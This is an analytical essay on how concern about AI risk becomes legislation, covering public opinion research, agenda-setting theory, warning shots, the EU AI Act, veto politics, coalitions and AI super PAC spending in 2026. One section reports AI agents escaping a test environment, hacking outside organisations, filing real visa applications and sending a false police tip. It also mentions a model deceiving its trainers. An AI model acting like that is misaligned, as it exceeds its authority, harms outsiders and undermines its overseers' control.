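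Zaller's theory predicts that if leaders of both parties say AI is dangerous, voters of both parties who follow politics will become more worried. If the leaders split, those voters should follow their own party's leaders, and their views should diverge. People who pay no attention to politics should change little in either case, because they hear little of what the leaders say.

### What moved concern about climate change

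Climate change is the closest test of these ideas for a slow, technical danger. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys, with more than 84,000 respondents, into a quarterly index of American concern from 2002 to 2010. They compared this index with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning, the economy and elite cues. To measure elite cues, they counted statements by each party in Congress, votes on climate bills, and hearings.

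Elite cues and the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage mattered too, but it largely followed what politicians were doing and the state of the economy. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and scientific information had very little.

Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are by climate* (2012) reports that the index stayed between about 41 and 45 until the end of 2005, meaning that roughly that percentage of Americans saw climate change as a serious threat. It then rose to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, when the parties in Congress agreed most on the issue and Republican senators such as John McCain were working with Democrats on legislation. It fell back below 45 by the end of 2008, as Republicans increasingly voted against environmental measures and the economy shrank. It rose again in the spring of 2009, when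 Democrats were issuing statements in support of a climate bill, but soon dropped.

J. Craig Jenkins, one of the researchers, concluded that "the politics overwhelms the science". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The study covers only 36 quarters, and several things happened at once in 2006 and 2007, when the economy was growing and Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out and won two Academy Awards. Politicians may also have spoken up because voters were already worried.

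When the researchers added the previous quarter's level of concern to their analysis, to allow for effects that carry over from one quarter to the next, none of their explanations remained statistically significant. They argued that this method is wrong for data like theirs and cited statisticians who agree, but a result that disappears under a common check deserves less confidence than the press release expressed.

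### Do politicians lead or follow?

The rival view is that politicians mostly talk about what people are already paying attention to. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) sorted tweets from 2013 and 2014 by members of Congress and the public into topics and checked whose attention moved first. Legislators were more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, even after the researchers allowed for media influence. Legislators also responded more to their own supporters than to the general public.

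*Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of floor speeches in Congress about climate change between 1996 and 2015, similarly found that members adapted to news stories and outside events.

These findings may be consistent with the research on elite cues. Events and public interest may determine when politicians talk about a subject, while what politicians say still influences which side their voters take. Barberá and colleagues measured how much attention people gave each topic. A voter who starts to tweet about AI before any senator does may still look to senators when deciding what the government should do.

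Zaller later moved somewhat towards the rival view. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he wrote that his book had overstated the importance of opinions that leaders create and understated the force of those they can't easily shape. Many people had views on dangerous AI long before any official mentioned it, if only from films. They also use chatbots and see what AI does at work, so politicians may struggle to persuade them that there is nothing to worry about.

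If politicians mostly follow public opinion, public concern could have caused most of the rise in statements by members of Congress during 2026. Campaigners who count those statements as a cause of the concern would then be mistaking an effect for a cause.

### 73% and 1%

Most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*.

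Each month Gallup asks a more open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents get no list of answers and can name more than one problem. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Only 1% gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI. In July the figure was below 0.5%.

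The true share for AI may be slightly higher. Gallup has no separate category for it, so someone who fears losing a job to AI might be counted under unemployment. The September interviews also began on the first of the month, probably before most of the warnings that alarmed Congress. But Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 people for its July poll, so the margin of error on such a rare answer is only about one percentage point, and the poll would have shown it if AI had become a leading public priority.

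A gap this large between the two kinds of question is normal. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) asked about 13 problems by name in April 2026. AI was not among them, but many of them match a category in Gallup's poll from the same month.

| Problem | Call it "very big" when asked | Name it unprompted as the most important |
|---|---|---|
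| Affordability of health care | 73% | 3% |
| Inflation | 66% | 11% |
| Federal budget deficit | 64% | 2% |
| Drug addiction | 55% | Less than 0.5% |
| Climate change | 39% | 1% |
| Illegal immigration | 38% | 11% |
| Unemployment | 36% | 2% |

The categories don't match exactly. Gallup's figure for immigration, for instance, covers immigration in general and could include people who think the government treats immigrants too harshly. Even so, almost the same share of Americans called climate change and illegal immigration very big problems, while about ten times as many named immigration as named climate change without a prompt.

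Zaller's model explains much of this. When people are asked whether AI threatens human survival, they answer with that idea fresh in their minds. When the question is open, they answer with whatever they were already thinking about, usually prices or the president. They can also say yes to the first question without choosing between AI and other problems, because a person can be concerned about 13 problems at once. Most people name only one or two in answer to the open question.

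Problems therefore compete for mentions in Gallup's poll. In early September 2001, 39% of Americans named an economic problem. By mid-October 20% did, although the economy had not recovered, because the terrorist attacks of 11 September had given people another problem to name.

It is also hard to know what people mean when they say AI worries them. Some campaigners report that many voters readily agree that "we could lose control" of AI. Sceptics reply that these voters are probably thinking of companies and employers using AI in ways ordinary people can't influence. Quinnipiac's question avoids that confusion by mentioning human survival, but its 73% combines people who are very concerned with people who are only somewhat concerned.

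### Which number should a politician watch?

The unprompted figure probably better reflects how much pressure politicians feel. People write to their representatives about what is on their minds, and Barberá and colleagues found that legislators follow what the public is talking about. Very few voters named AI as their top concern in September 2026, so senators probably felt little pressure to address it.

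But an issue can be politically powerful even when few people name it in a poll. In the same September poll, 1% of Americans named abortion and fewer than 0.5% named guns, yet both issues have ended political careers. Both have organised supporters who vote on the issue and remember how their representatives voted. One per cent of American adults is more than two million people, enough to matter if they are organised and concentrated among one party's supporters.

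The prompted figures are more useful for judging what would happen if AI became a priority. Since 64% say AI is developing too fast and 8% say too slowly, a politician who backs stricter rules has little reason to fear the general public, though donors and party leaders may object. If a serious accident put AI at the top of the news, most of the pressure would probably be for more control.

That could change if AI becomes a party issue, as climate change has. In Pew's April poll, 63% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans called climate change a very big problem. Voters had not split over AI in this way by October 2026, but members of Congress were already dividing by party, with most Republicans positive about AI in general and most Democrats critical. By Zaller's reasoning, Republican voters would become less worried if their leaders began to dismiss AI risk as a Democratic cause.

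### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from other harms?

Some critics of the 2023 extinction statement feared that talk of distant catastrophe would draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, focused on its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

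Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. They worried much more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the claim that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about the other. But the participants, like respondents in polls that ask about AI directly, could worry about any number of risks at once. The critics could still be right about legislators, who have to choose between a hearing on biased hiring software and one on superintelligence. The participants also read only a few headlines in an online survey, which is much weaker exposure than months of news about AI.

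The experiments didn't test whether it matters who gives the warning. Researchers could show several groups the same sentence about AI risk, attributed, depending on the group, to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator, a scientist or nobody. A week later they could ask everyone to name the country's most important problem, without mentioning AI. With about 770 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% in the share who name AI. If the senators' versions did no better than the anonymous one, campaigners would have less reason to collect politicians' signatures to reach the public.

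## How an issue reaches a legislature's agenda

Party leaders can follow only a few subjects closely, so legislatures put off most problems, even well-documented ones. A legislature does not have to vote on AI even when many people are worried about it.

Legislators have limited attention and more information than they can use. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) point out in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that lobbyists, think tanks and agencies all have reasons to supply information, because if one group keeps quiet, legislators hear only from its rivals. Their example of information being overlooked is Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. US policymakers had plenty of signs of trouble there but treated the matter as irrelevant until the press published photographs.

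### Long quiet, then a jump

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. For long periods, a small circle of specialists, officials and companies runs a policy with little involvement from the rest of the legislature. When the subject attracts wide attention, other committees, agencies and courts get involved, and the policy can change substantially in a few years.

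One of their cases is American nuclear power. For decades a single friendly committee in Congress oversaw the industry. Critics eventually took their complaints to other committees, regulators and courts, and the industry lost its protected position. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The two later looked for the same pattern in budgets. The older theory, incrementalism, held that policymakers mostly make small adjustments to last year's policy:

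P(t) = P(t − 1) + e(t)

Here P is the policy, such as the amount spent on a programme, and e is the sum of many small, unrelated influences. Sums like this follow a bell curve, so yearly changes in spending should too. They should also do so if policymakers weigh many indicators and respond in proportion, because the weighted sum roughly follows a bell curve even when the individual indicators don't.

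Changes in real budgets do not follow a bell curve. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) examined 3,581 yearly changes in categories of US federal spending between 1947 and 2009. Far more of them were close to zero or enormous than a bell curve predicts, and fewer were in between. Their l-kurtosis, a measure of this pattern, was 0.571, compared with 0.123 for a bell curve. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports the same pattern in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. In *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, Epp and Baumgartner removed quirks in the American data that might have produced the pattern and found that this made little difference.

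Elections explain little about how issues reach a legislature's agenda. Baumgartner and Epp counted the top and bottom 5% of budget changes as extreme. In presidents' first budgets, 10.12% of changes were extreme, compared with 10.04% in later ones.

The budget data fit the theory, but they can't show that ignored warnings caused the jumps. Disaster relief had 26 extreme changes and Social Security pensions had none, but hurricane damage also varies far more from year to year than the number of old people does. A government that paid for each year's hurricane damage would produce jumps without having neglected anything. Spending is also easier to adjust than regulation, which may require a new law to change.

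*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that resistance to change grows at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. The number of speeches about AI could therefore rise steadily for years while changes in the law are rare and large.

### Three streams and a window

John Kingdon, another political scientist, wanted to know why policymakers take up a subject when they do. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that three streams run largely independently of one another.

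The first stream consists of problems, which officials notice through statistics, crises and complaints. The second consists of proposals, which specialists draft and amend, often for years and sometimes before they have found a problem to attach them to. The third is politics, including elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, usually a person who was already promoting the proposal.

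Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down hospitals in March. A senator has a testing bill ready, but the president promises to veto it. Two years later a new president would sign the bill, but by then a banking crisis dominates the news. The country has never had public attention to the problem, a ready proposal and a willing president at the same time.

Some policy windows open on schedule, for instance when a law is about to expire, and others open without warning. A window closes when officials believe they have dealt with the problem, when the people in office change, or when nobody can offer a workable proposal.

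### How attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about how long public interest lasts. In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, he described a cycle that begins with a problem only specialists care about. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who assume the country can solve the problem if it tries. People gradually realise what they and others would have to give up to solve it. They become discouraged or bored, another issue takes over, and the first gets only occasional attention. But agencies and programmes created during the excitement usually survive and keep working on the problem.

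Downs expected public attention to rise and then fade for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and soon stop being exciting. AI only partly fits this description. Many people benefit from it, but a catastrophe would hurt everyone, and reporters keep getting new models to write about.

These accounts differ on what happens when small statements accumulate, for example when one more member of Congress warns about AI every week. According to Baumgartner and Jones, unanswered signals can build up until the legislature makes a much larger correction than the latest warning seems to justify. Kingdon thought that speeches, hearings and bills with no chance of passing "soften up" colleagues by getting them used to an idea, but that the idea still has to wait for a policy window. Downs's cycle implies that the public loses interest while the warnings continue.

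Whether a legislature acts on AI can depend on how quickly people forget about it. Suppose a legislature acts once attention to AI reaches 20 points, and new statements add 2 points a month. If nobody forgets anything, it acts after 10 months. If attention fades by 5% a month, it acts after 14. If attention fades by 15% a month, it levels off at about 13 points, because each month's statements only replace what people have forgotten, and the legislature never acts. An incident that added 8 points would then be enough to make it act, although the same incident would fall short of the threshold without the attention already built up.

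Nobody knows the real threshold or rate of forgetting. In newspaper experiments by King and colleagues, a few articles affected Twitter posts for less than a week. The public may therefore forget very quickly, though legislators who have put their names to a bill have more reason to remember.

### Why some disasters lead to laws

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland added that such events are fairly rare, that they cause harm or suggest that worse could follow, and that the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. This timing makes it hard for officials or companies to agree on a reassuring story before the public finds out. It also creates something close to common knowledge, because legislators can assume that their colleagues have seen the same pictures.

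Birkland compared hurricanes with earthquakes, both of which wreck American towns. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims, while after earthquakes it paid more attention to limiting damage from future ones. Seismologists and engineers had formed an organised group that could tell Congress what to do about earthquakes. No equivalent group existed for hurricanes at the time.

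A disaster can push a legislature to act on a proposal it already has. The US Congress had argued for about 15 years over a law on who should pay for oil spills, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The spill made further delay embarrassing, and in August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which used ideas that predated the spill and let states keep their stricter rules.

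People who expect early AI rules to do harm have reason to worry, because after a disaster legislators take up whatever proposals are ready, and those may not be good.

### The argument over warning shots

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe hope that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", will persuade governments to act in time. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* makes the case with a personal story. The author already knew the dangers of an unhealthy habit but ignored them until a routine blood test showed bad results. The test made the dangers feel real, and the author changed the habit almost at once. By this reasoning, one frightening incident could do more to persuade governments than years of briefings.

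Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, disagrees. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she argues that an incident works as a warning only if it shows people something they already believed would prove AI dangerous, they recognise it quickly, and it points to an obvious next step.

In Elmore's example, an AI that runs intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients because it has decided that this would minimise costs and suffering. The first reports come from one hospital at a time and blame a power cut or a faulty update. Some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest.

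Elmore also notes that many safety researchers had said that catching an AI deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop development. When an Anthropic experiment produced such behaviour, they argued over whether it was what they had meant, and the opportunity to act passed.

COVID-19 supports the sceptics up to a point. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book calling for a halt to superintelligence research, notes that biosecurity experts had long worried about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The pandemic drew the whole world's attention to viruses, and scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet no global ban followed. But a prepared group can take advantage of a shock even when its plan doesn't address the cause. The same page observes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States overthrew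 the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to.

But the attacks also count against the strongest version of Elmore's claim, that the response to an incident will be "directly proportional" to the work done beforehand. Congress created a federal airport security agency within ten weeks, and nobody had to teach the public that hijacked planes were dangerous. Similarly, Elmore calls ChatGPT an effective warning shot because almost everyone already believed that computers couldn't talk like that, but people hadn't learned this belief from campaigners. Preparation probably matters most when the cause of an incident is hard to see, as it would be in the hospital example.

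*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a longer list of conditions. The incident should be likely, early enough to act on, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People should blame AI for it and turn against AI development, and somebody should have a suitable policy ready. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be hard to blame on AI, because investigators often can't establish where a virus came from, let alone whether its maker used a chatbot. It might also increase enthusiasm for AI, as a tool for developing vaccines.

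A comparison of two cyberattacks suggests that public disruption can matter more than technical sophistication in getting an issue onto the agenda. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals used a less sophisticated attack against the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company suspended its pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-east. Within three weeks the US government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks, and Congress passed a wider reporting law the following March.

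However, the gradings leave out the last condition, a ready policy, because it depends little on the type of incident. Birkland's and Kingdon's work suggests that this condition often decides whether an incident leads to a law. The gradings may therefore be too pessimistic about particular incidents in a country where somebody has a bill ready, and not pessimistic enough in one where nobody does.

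A third position is that AI can reach the agenda without a disaster. *Warning shots* argues that concern is already growing fast, and that politicians will take AI seriously once they see that it could kill them too. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But understanding the danger led those governments to build the bomb, and officials who understand the power of superintelligence could likewise decide to get it first.

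Campaigners could also stage the event themselves. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests designing a demonstration and asking politicians beforehand what result would persuade them that action is needed. A politician who has publicly named a result will find it harder to dismiss if the demonstration produces it.

### The incidents of 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provided a partial test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Neither was a disaster on the scale campaigners had imagined.

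American politicians still responded quickly. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley used a hearing to promote a planned bill that would make companies liable for their agents' attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described his position as at odds with much of his party. Insiders' warnings in September may explain some of the later activity, but the House bill came before them.

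In October Anthropic disclosed another incident. It had told a model to practise filling in a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that within days a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling such incidents.

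Officials could hardly have written that guidance overnight, and researchers had been recommending incident reporting for years. The speed of the response therefore supports the view that preparation matters. The response also shows that a government can act on an incident that killed no one. But it consisted of voluntary guidance, a reporting process and some bills, which are much easier to agree on than binding limits on development.

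The guidance may affect how officials react to the next incident. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's safeguards, even if no outsider is harmed. It also covers near misses. A shared definition lets officials count these events, and Kingdon found that statistics such as a rising count could put a problem on the agenda.

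These incidents fail one of Birkland's conditions, however, because the public did not learn of them as they happened. The visa applications dated from May and August. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company noticed only in late September. A company that is the first to discover an incident can also be the first to explain it. Candid reports can expose it to lawsuits, as Hoefer notes, which gives it a reason to be vague.

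### A law that was already on its way

With the European Union's AI Act, the proposal came first. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applicants, and placed fewer requirements on the rest. General-purpose models, which can write poems, computer code or medical advice, fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use.

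The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service, records that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose AI models to the law. Governments had been discussing wording on general-purpose AI since late 2021, although ChatGPT usually gets the credit for the addition. They adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT came out, and left many details for later. The Parliament voted in June 2023, when chatbots were famous, and demanded much more than the governments had.

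The additions brought catastrophic risk into a law that was first written to address other concerns. The final text requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its preamble mentions models that help people develop biological weapons or are hard to control. Kingdon's theory explains the timing well. ChatGPT became famous while legislators were still working on an AI bill, so they could amend it instead of starting a new one.

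The Act took effect in stages, and a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed some of them.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or of children |
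| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and exams, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The delay was partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for technical standards on how companies should comply. As a result, the chapter that legislators added late has taken effect before much of the original plan. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

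Critics still disagree about whether the law requires too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus merely bought time. In an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, CeSIA and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rely on what developers say about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those statements.

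When the agent incidents became news, the Commission already had a law to use. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

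It is less clear whether the Act covers the summer's two incidents, which were the first big ones. The legislators had prepared for dangerous products, and the law exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both incidents took place during testing, so lawyers dispute how far the Commission's authority extends, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

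## How attention becomes a coalition that can pass a law, and what splits it

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should set up safety guardrails for AI. Almost any politician can agree with that, because it doesn't specify the guardrails.

Suppose 70 of the 100 US senators want an AI law. Thirty want mandatory testing of the most powerful models, 25 want protection for children who use chatbots, and 15 want a light national standard to replace state laws. If each group would rather have no law than either of the other groups' bills, the most popular bill gets 30 votes. Although most senators want an AI law, no bill has a coalition large enough to pass it.

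Members of the same party can split this way too. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some Democrats wanted to compromise on AI while others wanted sweeping rules, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft.

### The 60th senator and the 67th

In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel (1998) argued that a bill's fate usually depends on the vote that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that gives it a simple majority. If every member votes, a bill needs 218 votes in the House and, in practice, 60 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67.

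Senators can be ranked by how strongly they favor strict AI rules, starting with the most supportive. If the president will sign a bill, the 60th senator decides whether it passes. If he will veto it, the 67th senator is decisive, because everyone ranked higher already supports the bill and those ranked lower can't stop it. The same reasoning applies to the 60th senator when the president will sign.

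With 56 senators in the new Congress, Democrats will be four votes short of ending a filibuster and 11 short of overriding a veto. In the House, Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported 220 Democratic seats on election night, with some races undecided. That is enough for Democrats to pass a bill on their own but 70 short of an override. A veto is a real possibility. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the Trump administration. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the threat of a veto as a chance to get lighter rules.

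If Amram's count of 42 worried senators rose to 56 but all of them were Democrats, a filibuster could still stop their bill. The same bill could pass with only 40 worried senators if four were Republicans and the other Democrats voted with their party.

The theory also predicts how strict a law can be. Put policies on a scale from 0 (no federal rules) to 100 (a ban on developing superintelligence), and suppose each senator votes for whichever option is closer to the level they want. A senator who wants level v will accept a bill b in place of the current law q if

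|b − v| ≤ |q − v|

Suppose we score the strictness of AI law, with 0 meaning no federal rules, as now. The middle senator wants 50, and the senator ranked 67th from the strictest, whose vote is needed to override a veto, wants 20. The president wants 5, so he will veto anything above 10. The 67th senator will accept anything up to 40, because 40 is no further from 20 than 0 is. The strictest law that can survive a veto is therefore 40, although half of the Senate wants at least 50.

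The limit stays at 40 even if the 40 keenest senators become much more alarmed and want 90, but it rises to 50 if the senator in 67th place comes to want 25 instead of 20.

If Congress starts with a weak law at level 8, which this president would sign, the 67th senator will compare later bills with 8 instead of 0 and will accept nothing above 32. Campaigners who want strict rules thus have a reason to be wary of a modest first step, unless they expect experience with the law to change what senators want.

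Krehbiel uses the term "gridlock interval" for the range of existing laws that nobody has the votes to change. Supporters of strict rules can filibuster too. If the 41st-strictest senator wants 60, any law between 20 and 60 will stay as it is. The procedures that make an AI law hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use family leave as an example of gridlock. President George H. W. Bush vetoed bills on unpaid leave for workers in 1990 and 1992. Bill Clinton signed one in February 1993, 16 days after taking office. Public concern about new parents had changed little in the meantime, but the bill no longer needed two-thirds of Congress to override a veto.

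The theory ignores parties, a serious omission. Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, a set of student notes on the book, lists a rival view in which majority-party leaders block votes on bills that most of their members dislike. The threat of a filibuster also explains little about American lawmaking before the 1970s. And AI bills don't fit neatly on one scale, since a senator can support both strict testing and overriding state laws.

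### Allies who share a belief, and allies who share a rule

The political scientist Paul Sabatier, who developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s, thought that shared beliefs hold coalitions together. In his account, a coalition includes legislators, civil servants, campaigners, researchers and journalists, who may stay allied for a decade or more. They can disagree about details, such as the size of fines, but they need to agree on the basic questions in their field, which he called the policy core. For AI, one such question is whether companies or the government should decide when a model is safe.

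The economist Bruce Yandle gave a less flattering account of coalitions in 1983. When American towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet or share any beliefs. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers could offer them money.

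Coalitions of this second kind can shape what a law says. In the late 1970s, American rules effectively required new coal power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plants burned naturally low-sulphur coal from the West. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and Eastern mining interests, whose coal was high in sulphur, wanted to stop power companies from switching to Western coal.

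Sabatier's theory fits a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations sent to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, several groups concerned with AI catastrophe, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. They asked for mandatory standards set by the government rather than AI companies, for compulsory independent audits, and for states to keep the power to go further. They said child safety rules for chatbots also deserved attention but left them out of their minimum demands, so to sign, a child-safety group had to put its own main concern second.

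No union or AI company signed. Unions mostly want protection from job losses and from management by software, and they disagree about data centres, which provide construction jobs. National-security officials have reasons to support testing for weapons risks. But they also want American models to stay ahead of China's, and they may want to keep secret the test results that campaigners want published.

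AI companies are the obvious candidates for bootlegger. One national rulebook would be cheaper for them to follow than 50 state ones, and expensive tests would hurt a start-up more than OpenAI or Google. That gives legislators a reason to check who benefits from each clause, though the companies may be sincere and the rule may be a good one. Yandle's account also applies to opponents of regulation. A senator who sincerely fears China's army has a patriotic reason to favor light rules, which also suit a company that doesn't want to pay for tests.

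These groups mean different things by "federal standard", so they appear to agree when they don't. The letter's signatories want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by technology investors and executives, wants a national rule that replaces state laws.

Suppose a testing bill has 56 votes in the Senate. Adding rules on children's chatbots attracts five Republicans and loses one Democrat, which brings it to 60. AI companies then offer to drop their opposition if the bill overrides state laws. That attracts six more Republicans but drives away ten Democrats, and the bill is back to 56.

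### What happens when voters are watching

Public attention should make it easier to resist companies' demands. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers object. Few voters followed the subject, and managers usually got the rules they wanted because politicians depended on their expertise and had nothing to gain from a fight. Managers found it much harder to prevent government intervention on executive pay, which made voters angry.

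In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies across the American states. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on salient issues.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions that pollsters had put to the American public. They found that the average citizen's view had almost no separate effect on what the government did, once they allowed for the views of wealthy people and interest groups. All of these questions had been prominent enough for someone to run a poll. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that the rich got their way on only slightly more than half of the rest.

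Gun control shows that a salient, popular proposal can still fail to win the legislators whose votes decide whether it passes. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook elementary school in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. In April 2013, a proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate and failed because it needed 60.

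Salience probably weakens business most when voters can easily see whether they got what they wanted. Voters can see whether a data centre goes up at the edge of town, but hardly anyone will notice if a committee redefines "covered model" to exclude half the systems the bill was meant to cover. Even after a public fight over a law, officials usually write the detailed rules in the quiet conditions that Culpepper described.

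### Two networks of AI money

The 2026 midterm elections were the first in which AI companies and their critics spent heavily. They used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). AI companies and a few wealthy individuals had contributed more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026).

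The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money wasn't spent on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

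| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Alex Bores, about $15 million from Public First for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from a Leading the Future arm and a group that supports data centres | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
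| Florida 25th District | $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (Republican), about $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

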